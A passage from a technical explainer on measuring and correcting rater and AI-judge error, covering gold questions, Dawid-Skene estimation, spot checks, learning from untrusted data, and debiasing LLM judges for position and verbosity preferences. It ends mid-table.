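Every gold question takes the place of an ordinary item that the rater could have graded. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for numerical estimates such as prices. In their simplest model, a rater's answer is the true value, plus a constant offset that is particular to the rater, plus random noise. The company estimates each rater's offset from k gold questions, subtracts it from the rater's other answers, and averages the corrected answers to each item. If r raters answer each ordinary item, the average squared error is

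(noise variance / r) × (1 + 1/k).

The 1/k term comes from error in the estimated offsets. Using more gold questions reduces this error but leaves fewer answers for ordinary items, which reduces r. If each rater answers ℓ questions in total, the best number of gold questions is close to √ℓ.

For a rater who answers 100 questions, the exact optimum is 9 gold questions. Anything from 5 to 15 gives a squared error within 4% of the minimum, while using only one raises it by 65% and using 50 raises it by 67%. If raters differ in how noisy they are instead of in their offsets, the optimum is 12, and if they differ in both, it is 15. These last two figures come from an approximation for large numbers of raters and gold questions.

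The rule assumes that the company assigns items at random, that every rater answers the same number, and that raters behave on gold questions as they do on the rest. For pass/fail verdicts it is only a rough guide. It also applies only to the average of many raters, for which nine gold questions are enough because the errors in the raters' estimated offsets partly cancel. Nine are too few to decide whether to dismiss one particular rater, as the interval for 9 out of 10 shows.

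Liu, Steyvers and Ihler checked the rule on two real datasets. In one, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and in the other, 386 people forecast the points difference in 245 American football games. The rule predicted the best number of gold questions well for the football forecasts. For the price estimates, the best number was higher than the rule predicted, but using the predicted number barely increased the error.

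### Estimating errors from agreement

Raters' answers to ordinary items also contain information about their accuracy, even though nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to extract this information in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They considered cases where several doctors had recorded different histories for the same patient and no one could say which was correct.

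The method, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", alternates between estimating the truth and scoring the raters. Suppose the three raters from the panel above grade thousands of items, half of them good, and the company doesn't know their accuracies. It can start by treating the majority verdict as the truth. The best rater agrees with the majority on 82% of items and the other two on 76%. The company uses these figures to weight the three verdicts on each item and calculate the probability that the item is good. Scoring the raters against those probabilities gives new accuracy estimates of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.70, and the cycle repeats. By the sixth set of estimates, the accuracies are 0.77, 0.64 and 0.64, and the best rater's verdict outweighs the other two combined. Further rounds slowly bring the estimates closer to the true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

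It may seem odd that agreement alone can reveal who is accurate. But two raters who make independent mistakes agree more often the more accurate they both are. When half the items are good and each rater is equally accurate on good and bad ones, their agreement rate is

(1 + J₁ × J₂) / 2,

where J is Youden's J, here twice the accuracy minus one. The best rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. The products of the Js are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two larger products and dividing by the smallest gives the square of the best rater's J, 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, which means an accuracy of 0.9.

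The square root could also be −0.8, which would give the three raters accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 and produce exactly the same pattern of agreement. When the algorithm starts from the majority verdict, it reaches the solution with the positive root, which is wrong if most raters are worse than guessing.

Gold questions remove the ambiguity. The company fixes the probability on those items at 0 or 1 in every round instead of estimating it, so it treats each rater's record on them as fact. It needs very few of them. The best rater, for example, is 729 times as likely to answer three gold questions correctly with an accuracy of 0.9 as with an accuracy of 0.1.

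#### The full model

Dawid and Skene's model has a separate table of error rates for each rater, with the probability of every possible label for every true category. It also estimates how common each category is. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case with two categories, which can stand for good and bad answers. Only 20% of the answers are good, and the three raters pass them at these rates:

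| | Passes good answers | Passes bad answers | Verdict on this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 75% | 40% | Pass |
| Rater B | 65% | 30% | Pass |
| Rater C | 90% | 20% | Reject |

For a good answer, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and for a bad one it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The probability that the answer is good is therefore only 11%, even though two of the three raters voted for it. This is partly because good answers are scarce, but even if half of all answers were good, the probability would be 34%.

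A rater with a strong bias can still be informative in this model. Only a rater whose J is zero, such as one who passes 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, gets no weight.

Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to label the senses of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. Most of the labels had high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed, and collecting the data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

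The weak point is again the assumption that raters make mistakes independently. In another project that Passonneau and Carpenter mention, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. Raters who share mistakes agree more often, so the model overestimates their accuracy.

#### When to rely on gold alone

If the model is right, scoring raters on ordinary items as well as gold questions reduces the number of gold questions needed. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found that the best number of gold questions is about the number of answers per rater divided by the square root of the number of ordinary items. With 100 answers per rater and 2,500 ordinary items, two gold questions are enough, compared with nine when raters are scored on gold questions alone.

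But this saving depends on an accurate model of how raters err. They also simulated raters with individual offsets and analysed the answers with a model that assumed there were none. The best number of gold questions rose to almost half of each rater's work, and the results were still worse than those from scoring raters on gold alone. A company that doubts its model is safer with the simpler method.

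### Severity and drift

Suppose a rater marks essays from 0 to 5 and always gives exactly one mark too few. The rater gets every gold question wrong, so any weighting based on accuracy would mean discarding their marks or treating them as noise. Adding one to each mark would correct the error, just as adding a constant would for the AI models that marked student projects too harshly.

In the price estimates, all 155 students tended to guess too low. Any weighted average of low guesses is also low, so Liu, Steyvers and Ihler got much better results by estimating and subtracting each student's offset than by weighting students by their estimated noise. In the football forecasts, people had no consistent offset but differed in how noisy they were, so weighting worked better than subtracting offsets. A model with both offsets and noise levels was best on both datasets when each rater answered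 many questions, but it could overfit when each answered few.

Exam scoring has long used a more detailed version of the same idea. In a large exam, each essay may get only one or two raters, so a candidate's mark depends on who happens to read it. The *many-facet Rasch model* separates the candidate's contribution from the rater's. For each step on the marking scale, it assumes that

log-odds of the higher mark = candidate's ability − task's difficulty − rater's severity − difficulty of that step.

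If a rater is more severe than average by 0.7, the odds of getting the higher of any two adjacent marks are halved. A candidate with an even chance of a 4 rather than a 3 from an average rater has a one in three chance from this one. After estimating all the terms together, the exam board can report the mark the candidate would have received from a rater of average severity.

The model can compare two raters only if they have marked some of the same essays or are linked through other raters by shared essays. If one team marks only essays from one school and another team marks only essays from a second school, low marks at the first school could mean severe raters or weak candidates, and there is no way to tell which from the marks. Even with plenty of overlap, the marks show only how severe the raters are relative to each other, so if every rater marks one point too low, comparing their marks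 will not reveal the error.

Exam boards can solve both problems with *seeded* essays, which senior examiners have already scored. When every rater marks some of the same seeds, the boards can compare all the raters with one another and fix the absolute level of their scores.

Spreading seeds through the queue also lets the board detect *drift*, a change in a rater's severity over time. A rater may start out generous and become stricter after a week of weak essays, or grow careless when tired. The board can track the gap between the rater's marks and the known ones in each batch, since a single figure for severity would average the two periods and be wrong for both. If a rater's marks on seeds typically vary by one mark for reasons other than severity, the board needs about 16 seeds per batch to estimate the gap to within half a mark. When the gap grows too large, the board can stop the rater,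 retrain them and have someone else re-mark the essays they marked since the last acceptable batch.

A severity model can't correct for carelessness, and a single severity figure can't correct the scores of a rater who is harsh only on short essays. To correct those scores, the model needs a separate severity term for each kind of essay, and enough seed essays of each kind to estimate it.

### Paying for careful work

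Raters choose how much effort to make, and the scoring can influence that choice, so a rater's accuracy is not the fixed quantity we have assumed so far. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract that pays a base rate plus a bonus if the rater's estimated performance on gold questions reaches a threshold.

If raters never changed their behaviour, the chance that a good one missed the bonus through bad luck would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions, n. But a rater who is almost certain to get the bonus can put in less effort at little risk. The company therefore has to set the threshold close to the level of work it wants, and raters at that level will sometimes fall just short. In the best contract of this type, their chance of missing the bonus falls only in proportion to 1 / √(n log n), so going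 from 10 gold questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5. Paying in proportion to the rater's average performance on gold questions approaches the ideal outcome faster, but gives the company less control over how hard raters work.

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for choosing gold questions and suggest using between a few tens and a hundred of them. The answer should be certain, because a wrong answer to a question that divides careful people doesn't show carelessness. The question should also resemble the ordinary work, so that raters treat it the same way.

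To find such questions among pairs of AI answers, they use a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They pick the pairs on which its predictions are most confident and suggest that experts check the selection. On most of six datasets, the reward model's predictions matched the recorded preferences for over 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

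These two criteria conflict, since the questions with the most certain answers are often the easiest. Raters will tend to score higher on them than on ordinary items, so these scores are better for detecting inattention than for setting log-odds weights.

They tested the approach with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. Each person chose the safer of two AI answers in nine cases and got a bonus for answering both of the hidden gold questions correctly. For half of the participants, the gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs with clear answers. For the other half, the same pairs came with an instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. This is how the participants did on the other seven questions:

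| | Both gold questions right | At least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The result weakly favours ordinary-looking questions. With 45 people in each half and seven questions per person, chance alone would typically change the difference between 11.1 and 7.0 by about five points or more. The experiment shows only how well each type of question separates careful raters from careless ones. It doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered the same one.

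### Telling raters how they did

Hidden gold questions measure raters without teaching them anything. With *visible gold*, the rater sees the correct answer right after responding. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested visible gold in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) by having crowd workers draw a box around every face in a photograph. The photographs had up to 14 faces, and accuracy dropped as the number of faces rose.

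They compared five common remedies: paying more for photographs with more faces, offering bonuses afterwards, splitting the job into smaller parts, having workers improve on each other's boxes, and adding visible gold. Only visible gold improved the results. It worked better when workers met it at the start and at regular intervals, and better still when they received warnings for poor results and bonuses for good ones. The final version also adjusted how often each worker was tested, and produced boxes 7.5% more accurate than those drawn without visible gold.

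The choice of examples matters, because raters learn from them. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which training was most effective when the examples contained each possible answer equally often. A rater who sees mostly passing examples may become too inclined to pass. Once a rater has seen the answer to a gold question, the company can't use that question to test them again, so showing raters the answers requires a larger supply of gold questions.

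### Spot checks and payment for agreement

When trusted labels are scarce, raters can be paid for agreeing with each other. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules based on this idea, under which honest, careful grading is each rater's best choice as long as all the others grade honestly and carefully too. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that raters can also agree without grading carefully. In their main example, students grade each other's essays. Every student can see at a glance how long an essay is, so if they all grade by length, they agree perfectly without reading the essays.

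More elaborate payment rules are designed to make honest grading the most rewarding outcome for every rater. Gao and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee this if it uses only the raters' reports and no advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. Such a rule can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. If reading an essay takes effort and checking its length takes none, there are always situations in which every rater is better off when they all grade by length.

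The alternative is a *spot check*. With some probability, a trusted grader also marks the item and the rater's pay depends on matching that grade. Otherwise the rater gets a fixed amount. Careful work is then worthwhile if

chance of a check × extra reward that careful work earns in a check ≥ cost of the effort.

Suppose a rater earns $1 for matching the trusted grade on a checked item. A careful rater matches it 90% of the time, a rater who looks only at length matches it 60% of the time, and reading an item carefully takes effort the rater values at 3 cents. Careful reading then raises the expected payment on a checked item by $0.30, so checking 10% of the items is enough to cover the effort (0.1 × $0.30 = $0.03). This holds whatever the other raters do.

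Paying raters for agreement on the unchecked items increases the need for checks. Suppose a match with another rater on an unchecked item also pays $1, and half of the essays are good. Two careful raters agree 82% of the time, while two who grade by length always agree. The company now has to check 44% of the items for raters to be better off all grading carefully than all grading by length. If the raters have already settled on grading by length, a single careful rater agrees with them only 58% of the time, and the company has to check 63% of the items for a rater to benefit from switching to careful grading.

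Gao and colleagues prove that the simpler scheme never needs more checks than the combined one for any of the payment rules of this kind that they knew of. The proof assumes a particular form of spot-check reward and a low-effort signal that is evenly distributed. They treat the rewards as free, as they are when students earn marks. A company that pays money also has to weigh the size of the reward against the number of checks. With a reward of $3 instead of $1, it would need to check only 3.3% of the items in the example. An earlier system based on spot checks worked well in a large university class over three years.

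### When raters recognise the gold

All of these uses depend on raters treating gold questions like the rest of their work. Once raters can recognise gold questions, their scores on them stop measuring ordinary work. A rater who is careful on gold questions and guesses on everything else might have an accuracy of 0.95 on the gold questions and 0.5 on the rest. The gold score would give this rater a log-odds weight of 2.9, higher than that of an honest rater with an accuracy of 0.9, even though the first rater's ordinary verdicts are worthless.

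Raters can recognise gold questions by an odd format, an explicit instruction or repetition. Ordinary items usually go to a few raters each, while a small pool of gold questions goes to everyone, so raters who compare their questions can identify the gold ones, as Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves point out. Companies can make this harder by retiring questions that many raters have seen and by enlarging the pool, for example by automatically generating new gold questions from items they have already labelled.

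Raters can't recognise a spot check if the company chooses the item after they have graded it. But spot checks are more expensive, because each trusted label tests only the few raters who graded that item, while the same gold question can test hundreds.

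## What untrusted judgements cannot settle without trusted ones

Most of these methods use untrusted judgements to get more from a small number of trusted labels, and Dawid and Skene's method can even estimate raters' accuracy from agreement alone. But untrusted judgements alone cannot settle some questions, however many the developer collects, because two incompatible accounts of the truth would produce exactly the same judgements. This can happen when most raters are unreliable. It also happens when a judge favours a feature of the answers, such as length, that may or may not go with quality.

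### When agreement points to the wrong answer

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) cites research in which more than 60% of people confidently answered yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, and asking ten times as many people would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Grades can be systematically wrong if most raters take a shortcut, such as the grading by length that Gao and colleagues describe. Suppose 60 of 100 raters grade essays by length and the other 40 by quality. The grades will fall into two groups, with close agreement within each, but we can't tell from the grades alone which group to believe, however many raters there are.

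Panels of AI judges can have this problem without any bad intent, because different models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another (whether it follows, contradicts or does neither) for 1,000 pairs, and took the majority view of 100 people as the truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey sampling, the panel was therefore worth

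9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes,

and even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong answer, so unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of gaps like this one, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. No set of weights can recover an answer that none of the judges gave. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" are defensible minority readings.

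### Reducing the data to a short list

The data can narrow down the truth even when most raters are unreliable. If at least 30% of raters are reliable and agree with each other, they form one of at most three separate groups that large, so about three candidates for the truth remain.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) developed this idea for statistical estimation in general. It assumes that a share α of the data is good and that the rest can be anything, including data an adversary chose after seeing the good part. In *list-decodable learning*, the method returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. In *semi-verified learning*, the method also receives a small set of verified data, which it can use to pick from the list.

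An adversary can't easily keep the truth off the list. Bad data that resemble the good data shift a candidate answer only slightly. Bad data that differ a lot from the good data form a group of their own, which the method can separate. For the average of data whose standard deviation is at most σ in any direction, Charikar and colleagues prove that about 1/α candidates are enough, and that the best of them has an error of at most a constant times

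σ × √[log(2/α) / α].

When a smaller share of the data is good, the list is therefore longer and its best candidate is less accurate. When at least 51% of the data are good, the list needs only one entry.

Picking from the list takes few trusted labels, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose the raters who grade by quality and the raters who grade by length disagree on 30% of the essays, and neither group makes random mistakes. One trusted label on a disputed essay then shows which group is right. Ten randomly chosen essays have a 97% chance of including at least one disputed essay, whether there are 100 essays or a million. If the groups make random mistakes, it takes more labels to tell them apart, but the number still doesn't depend on how many essays there are.

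### Raters who collude

In a large project, two raters may never see the same item, so the developer can't group raters by comparing their answers directly. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that grouping them is still possible. In the paper's main setting, there are as many raters as items, and a share α of the raters are reliable. The others may collude, and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. Each rater grades a random selection of items, and the project manager grades a few too. The aim is to find the best items, which make up a share β of the total.

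The algorithm estimates which items each rater would put in the top β if that rater had graded everything. Reliable raters would choose much the same items, so the algorithm looks for a table of choices with few distinct patterns. It then scores each rater's estimated choices against the manager's grades and combines those that match best. Every rater's top group is the same size. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a tenth.

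With 99% probability, the average quality of the chosen items is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the numbers of grades are at least some constant times

- 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴) for each rater
- log[1 / (α × β × ε)] / (β × ε²) for the manager.

Neither number grows with the size of the project. The manager's number also hardly depends on α, so having fewer reliable raters mainly increases the raters' work.

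The manager's own grades are necessary if fewer than half the raters are reliable. Dishonest raters could grade as the reliable ones do but shuffle the essays, so that essay 7 always gets the grade that essay 12 deserves. They would agree with one another exactly as often as the reliable raters do, so only an outside judgement of some essays can show which group gave the right grades to the right essays.

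The guarantee holds only if reliable raters make independent errors and rank items roughly as the manager would, though some can be harsher than others. The manager also has to grade after everyone else, as in a spot check, so that dishonest raters can't adapt to the manager's grades.

These bounds describe how the work grows, but they are far too large to use for planning. Suppose a fifth of the raters are reliable (α = 0.2), the manager wants the best fifth of the items (β = 0.2), and ε is 0.1. Leaving out the constants and the logarithm, the manager grades 500 items and each rater grades 6.25 million. Steinhardt and colleagues expect that the number for raters can be reduced. The manager's number is already close to the minimum when α is no larger than β, as in this example.

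### How small the reliable minority can be

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, found the exact limit for yes/no items when raters are extremely plentiful. Each rater grades r random items, and good raters get each item wrong with probability p, independently. The good raters' share α is large enough if

α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r.

An example with two items and good raters who are always right shows where this comes from. The items can be good–good, good–bad, bad–good or bad–bad. If 30% of raters are good, at least 30% of the answers match the true pattern. The four patterns' shares average 25%, so at least one pattern has a share of 25% or less and can't be the true one. If only 25% of raters are good, the others can split equally between the three false patterns. Every pattern then has a share of 25%, and the answers contain no information about which one is true.

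In general there are 2^r patterns, and good raters report the true one with probability (1 − p)^r. The data can rule something out whenever α × (1 − p)^r exceeds 1 / 2^r, which is the threshold above. These are the shares of good raters it requires:

| Items per rater (r) | No mistakes (p = 0) | One in ten wrong (p = 0.1) | Three in ten wrong (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 51% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 19% |
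| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Ruling out one pattern of labels for each set of items isn't enough to identify the correct labels. For example, if no pair can have one good and one bad item, the items are either all good or all bad, and one trusted label determines which.

The general method also combines exclusions with trusted labels. When each rater grades two items, every pair of items has at least one excluded pattern, so each item has one value, good or bad, that would settle at least half of the other items if it were true. The algorithm guesses that every item has the opposite, less informative value, and checks this guess on a random sample of trusted labels. If the guess passes, it is right for nearly all the items. If it fails on some item, that item has its informative value, which settles at least half of the others. In either case, the algorithm repeats the process on the items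 that remain. For larger r, it first reduces exclusions on sets of r items to exclusions on smaller sets.

The number of trusted labels needed doesn't depend on the number of items, but it can still be large. If each rater grades r = 5 items and the tolerated error is 10%, the bound for the fast algorithm is about 10,000 labels, before constants and logarithms. A much slower method needs about 150 before constants. The number of raters is a bigger problem, because many raters must grade each possible set of r items. For n items this takes roughly n^r raters, or 10^15 for 1,000 items and r = 5. The model also assumes that the developer assigns items at random and draws the trusted labels at random. Meister and Valiant leave open whether a similar threshold is possible with far fewer raters.

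They also point out that "good" need not mean accurate. A company might have product ratings from many customers without knowing which are students. If it hires a few students to rate a random selection of products, it could in principle recover students' opinions of nearly all the products, even if students are a small minority in the data. If it hired pensioners instead, the same untrusted ratings would give a different answer, because the trusted labels determine whose opinion the method recovers.

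### Removing unreliable raters while training a classifier

Zeng and Shen extend the semi-verified approach to training a classifier on labels from a crowd. They aim for *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which means that the classifier has a high probability of being wrong on at most a chosen share of new items. They use trusted labels to remove unreliable raters during training.

Suppose 40% of raters are careful and never wrong. If more than 60% of raters agree on an item, at least one careful rater must be among them, so the majority is right. If 60% or fewer agree, the developer gets a trusted label for that item and drops everyone who got it wrong. Each side has at least 40% of the raters, so this removes at least 40% of the pool and no careful raters. Careful raters then make up at least two thirds of the remaining pool. If only 20% of raters are careful at the start,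 the same procedure needs at most four trusted labels. Unreliable raters can stay in the pool only by giving right answers, which does no harm.

The real algorithm uses more cautious thresholds because it sees only a sample of raters for each item. It also allows careful raters to make some mistakes, but their error rate on every item must be below α / 16. With 40% careful raters (α = 0.4), they must be right more than 97.5% of the time even on the hardest items. If this holds, and the right classifier is of a type that can be learned efficiently from correct labels, the number of trusted labels needed does not grow with the size of the training set.

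### When a preference looks like quality

A single judge can leave the truth just as uncertain. Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers and chooses partly by quality and partly because it likes elaborate answers. The natural way to correct for this is to add the preference to a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer a quality score and predicts the winner from the difference:

log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (x of A − x of B) + κ.

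Here x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the strength of the judge's preference for elaboration, and κ is the advantage of the answer shown first, which is A. The developer fits the model to the judge's verdicts and reports the quality scores as free of bias.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that verdicts alone can't separate the quality of elaborate answers from c, the judge's preference for them. Let x be 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 otherwise. If we add any number δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract δ from c, the quality difference rises by δ × (x of A − x of B) and the preference term falls by the same amount, so every predicted verdict stays the same.

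For example, let A be a terse answer with a quality of 2, let B be an elaborate one with a quality of 1, and let c be 1.5. The judge treats B as if its quality were 2.5, so A wins 38% of the time (ignoring order). But a judge with no preference for elaboration would give the same result if B's quality really were 2.5. A is better under the first explanation and B under the second, and no comparison with a third answer can show which explanation is right.

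Xu and colleagues tested whether this holds for real judges, using 48 sets of verdicts from four open models. For each set, they tried a range of values of c and refitted the quality scores each time. The model fitted equally well at every value, to four decimal places. This was true with 240 comparisons and with 6,320. They note that specialists in psychological testing have long known about this problem, but that people who correct AI judges have overlooked it.

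#### What more comparisons can settle

A developer can measure a judge's constant preference for the first or second position without trusted labels by showing it the same two answers in both orders. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is enough. If a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 55% when it comes second, the log-odds of picking A are about 1.4 and 0.2. Their average, 0.8, is A's advantage with the position effect removed, and half their difference, 0.6, is the position effect. With only one order, the developer could not separate the two. The advantage of 0.8 still includes any preference for elaborate answers, since A is just as elaborate in either position.

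The BayesJudge model also estimates human raters' error rates without trusted labels, but its estimates, like those from Dawid and Skene's method, can be wrong when most raters are unreliable.

### When the usual correction helps or hurts

Software still returns a single value of c, because the usual model includes a mild starting assumption that quality and elaboration are unrelated. The model treats whatever part of the apparent quality rises with elaboration as bias. The estimate is roughly

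c = covariance of apparent quality and x / variance of x,

pulled slightly towards zero. This is the slope of a line through the data, so it is no surprise that simply subtracting a length trend from the ordinary scores worked equally well in the paper's tests.

The correction is therefore only as good as its assumption. Xu and colleagues first tested it where the assumption was true by construction. Each set had 30 short texts about the Moon, assembled from true and false statements, and about half of the texts had authoritative-sounding phrases that added no information. The task was to find the five texts without any false statements. They then turned to existing datasets:

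| Answers | Does length or elaboration go with quality? | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon texts, judged by Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Moon texts, judged by GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Moon texts, judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| LLMBar, one of the sets with attractive but worse answers | No | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| SummEval, summaries of articles | Yes | 0.52 | 0.43 |
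| Nectar, seven answers to each prompt | Yes | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The LLMBar figures measure agreement with human verdicts, and the other figures measure the share of the best items that the method found. On the Moon texts, the correction helped cheap judges that strongly preferred elaborate texts. Most of the stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five texts without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred terse texts and did worse with the correction.

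On LLMBar, the team fitted the correction to human verdicts, so the gain shows that the judge's preference for length was misleading there, but it doesn't show that a method without trusted labels would have discovered this. On Nectar, the ranking treated as truth comes from GPT-4, which itself rewards detail, so the correction may only have removed a preference that the judge and GPT-4 share.

In simulations, the benefit fell steadily as the correlation between true quality and elaboration rose, and then became a loss. The correlation at which this happened ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mostly on the strength of the judge's preference and the number of items. A developer can't look up this threshold, and can't measure the correlation without knowing the true quality of some answers.

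### Testing the correction with trusted anchors

A few trusted labels can show whether the correction helps, even if they are too few to estimate c well. Xu and colleagues use what they call *anchors*, which are pairs of answers with a trusted verdict from people or a much stronger judge. The developer fits the model with and without the correction, and uses the correction only if the corrected model agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one.

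They tried this on 60 sets of items and five judges, redrawing the anchors 100 times for each set:

| Number of anchors | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction used where it helps | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Correction used where it hurts, out of 6,000 decisions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of best items found, where correction helps | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

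With ten or more anchors, the test never allowed a harmful correction, but with only 60 sets, the true rate of sets with such a mistake could still be as high as 6%. The test was much worse at allowing helpful corrections, rejecting them about two thirds of the time with ten anchors. Even with 40 anchors, the share of the best items found was 0.76, compared with 0.61 if the developer never corrected and 0.85 if they always did.

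At the study's prices, 40 anchors from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons for one set. The developer can spread this cost over many sets of the same kind if elaboration is equally misleading in all of them.

### Comparing two versions of the same content

The developer can also measure c by changing what the judge compares. In *paired rendering*, each answer appears in a terse and an elaborate version with the same content. When the judge compares the two versions, their quality cancels out, leaving only c and the position effect. The developer can remove the position effect by showing both orders. If the judge picks the elaborate version 82% of the time in either order, the log-odds are 1.5, so c is 1.5. In the earlier example, subtracting c reduces B's apparent quality of 2.5 to a true quality of 1, so A is the better answer.

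Xu and colleagues showed the difference using the same 48 sets of verdicts. The texts came in pairs, each made up of two versions. In the first analysis, the model gave the two versions separate quality scores, and the verdicts gave no information about c. When the model gave them a single shared score, the fit depended clearly on c. With eight pairs of texts, the log-likelihood varied by 10.8 over the range of values they tried, which means the best value of c made the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst. With 40 pairs it varied by 172.7, so adding comparisons now helped to estimate c, which it had not done with separate scores.

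Paired rendering requires trusted knowledge that the two versions are equally good, even though it needs no trusted verdicts. That was certain for the Moon texts because the added phrases were empty. In a real answer, an extra sentence may explain something the reader needs, and a preference for it is then partly a preference for quality. The measured preference also applies only to the kind of elaboration tested. In separate trials, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time when the content was equal, but it marked down answers padded with obvious filler. A correction based on word count would treat both kinds of text alike.

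### Correcting judges towards their consensus

Without trusted labels, a developer can use several judges and pull each one towards their average. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for ten models that answer questions and judge one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts produce Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players. A small neural network, trained to bring every judge's ratings closer to the average across judges, adjusts how much each verdict changes the ratings. Its inputs include how similar each answer is to the judge's own, so that it can detect judges that favour answers like theirs.

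The method assumes that the judges' biases differ and partly cancel. Suppose three judges' scores for a model are off by +3, −2 and −1 points. Their average bias is zero, so moving all three scores to the average removes the bias. If the scores are off by +3, +2 and +1 points instead, they all end up 2 points too high. The judges then agree perfectly, but their total bias is unchanged. The paper acknowledges that a bias shared by most judges would survive and might become stronger.

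On 100 new prompts with human preference labels, the adjustment reduced the spread between judges by 63% and raised their average correlation with the human labels from 0.65 to 0.81. But averaging the judges' unadjusted ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so a developer who only wants a ranking would do better to use that average.

Another result shows why agreement between judges is a poor measure of success. When the team removed the inputs about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another slightly more than they did under the full method, but their correlation with the human labels fell to 0.51, below its starting value. The paper calls this a "false consensus". Without the human labels, it would have looked like an improvement.

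Averaging judges' verdicts cancels biases only where they run in opposite directions. Of the 15 judges that Xu and colleagues tested on the Moon texts, ten favoured the answer shown first and five the one shown second, so averaging would remove some of the position effect. A developer can also measure that effect without trusted judgements, by swapping the order of the answers. But 13 of the 15 judges favoured elaborate answers, and averaging would preserve that preference.

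## Reusing a correction on new models, new data and later dates

A developer who has paid for 200 trusted labels will want to reuse them later for a new model, a new batch of questions or a new version of the judge. Whether the old correction still works depends on what has changed, because each correction relies on a different feature of the old data staying the same.

### What each correction assumes

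Suppose the calibration set comes from an earlier project in which 75% of the answers were good, but only 50% of the new answers are. The judge from the running example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both sets. It passed 75% of the old answers, so the average gap between label and verdict was zero. It passes 60% of the new answers. PPI adds the old gap to that score and returns 0.60, which is ten percentage points too high. Rogan–Gladen returns (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.50, which is correct.

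A mapping from verdicts to probabilities does worse than PPI. In the old data, 90% of passed answers and 30% of rejected ones were good. In the new data, 60% of answers passed, so the mapping gives an average of 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66. But the true shares have fallen to 75% and 12.5%, because both depend on the overall share of good answers.

Now suppose instead that the judge's errors change. A new model has a true accuracy of 0.50, and the judge catches only half of its incorrect answers, so specificity falls to 0.5. The judge passes 70% of the answers, and Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates returns (0.70 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.67. This table shows what every correction gives in the two cases when the developer reuses the old calibration set:

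| Correction | What must stay the same | Fewer good answers (truth 0.50) | Lower specificity as well (truth 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the old labels | Share of good answers | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Score mapping, or PPI++ with the old weight | Chance that a pass or a fail is good | 0.66 | 0.72 |
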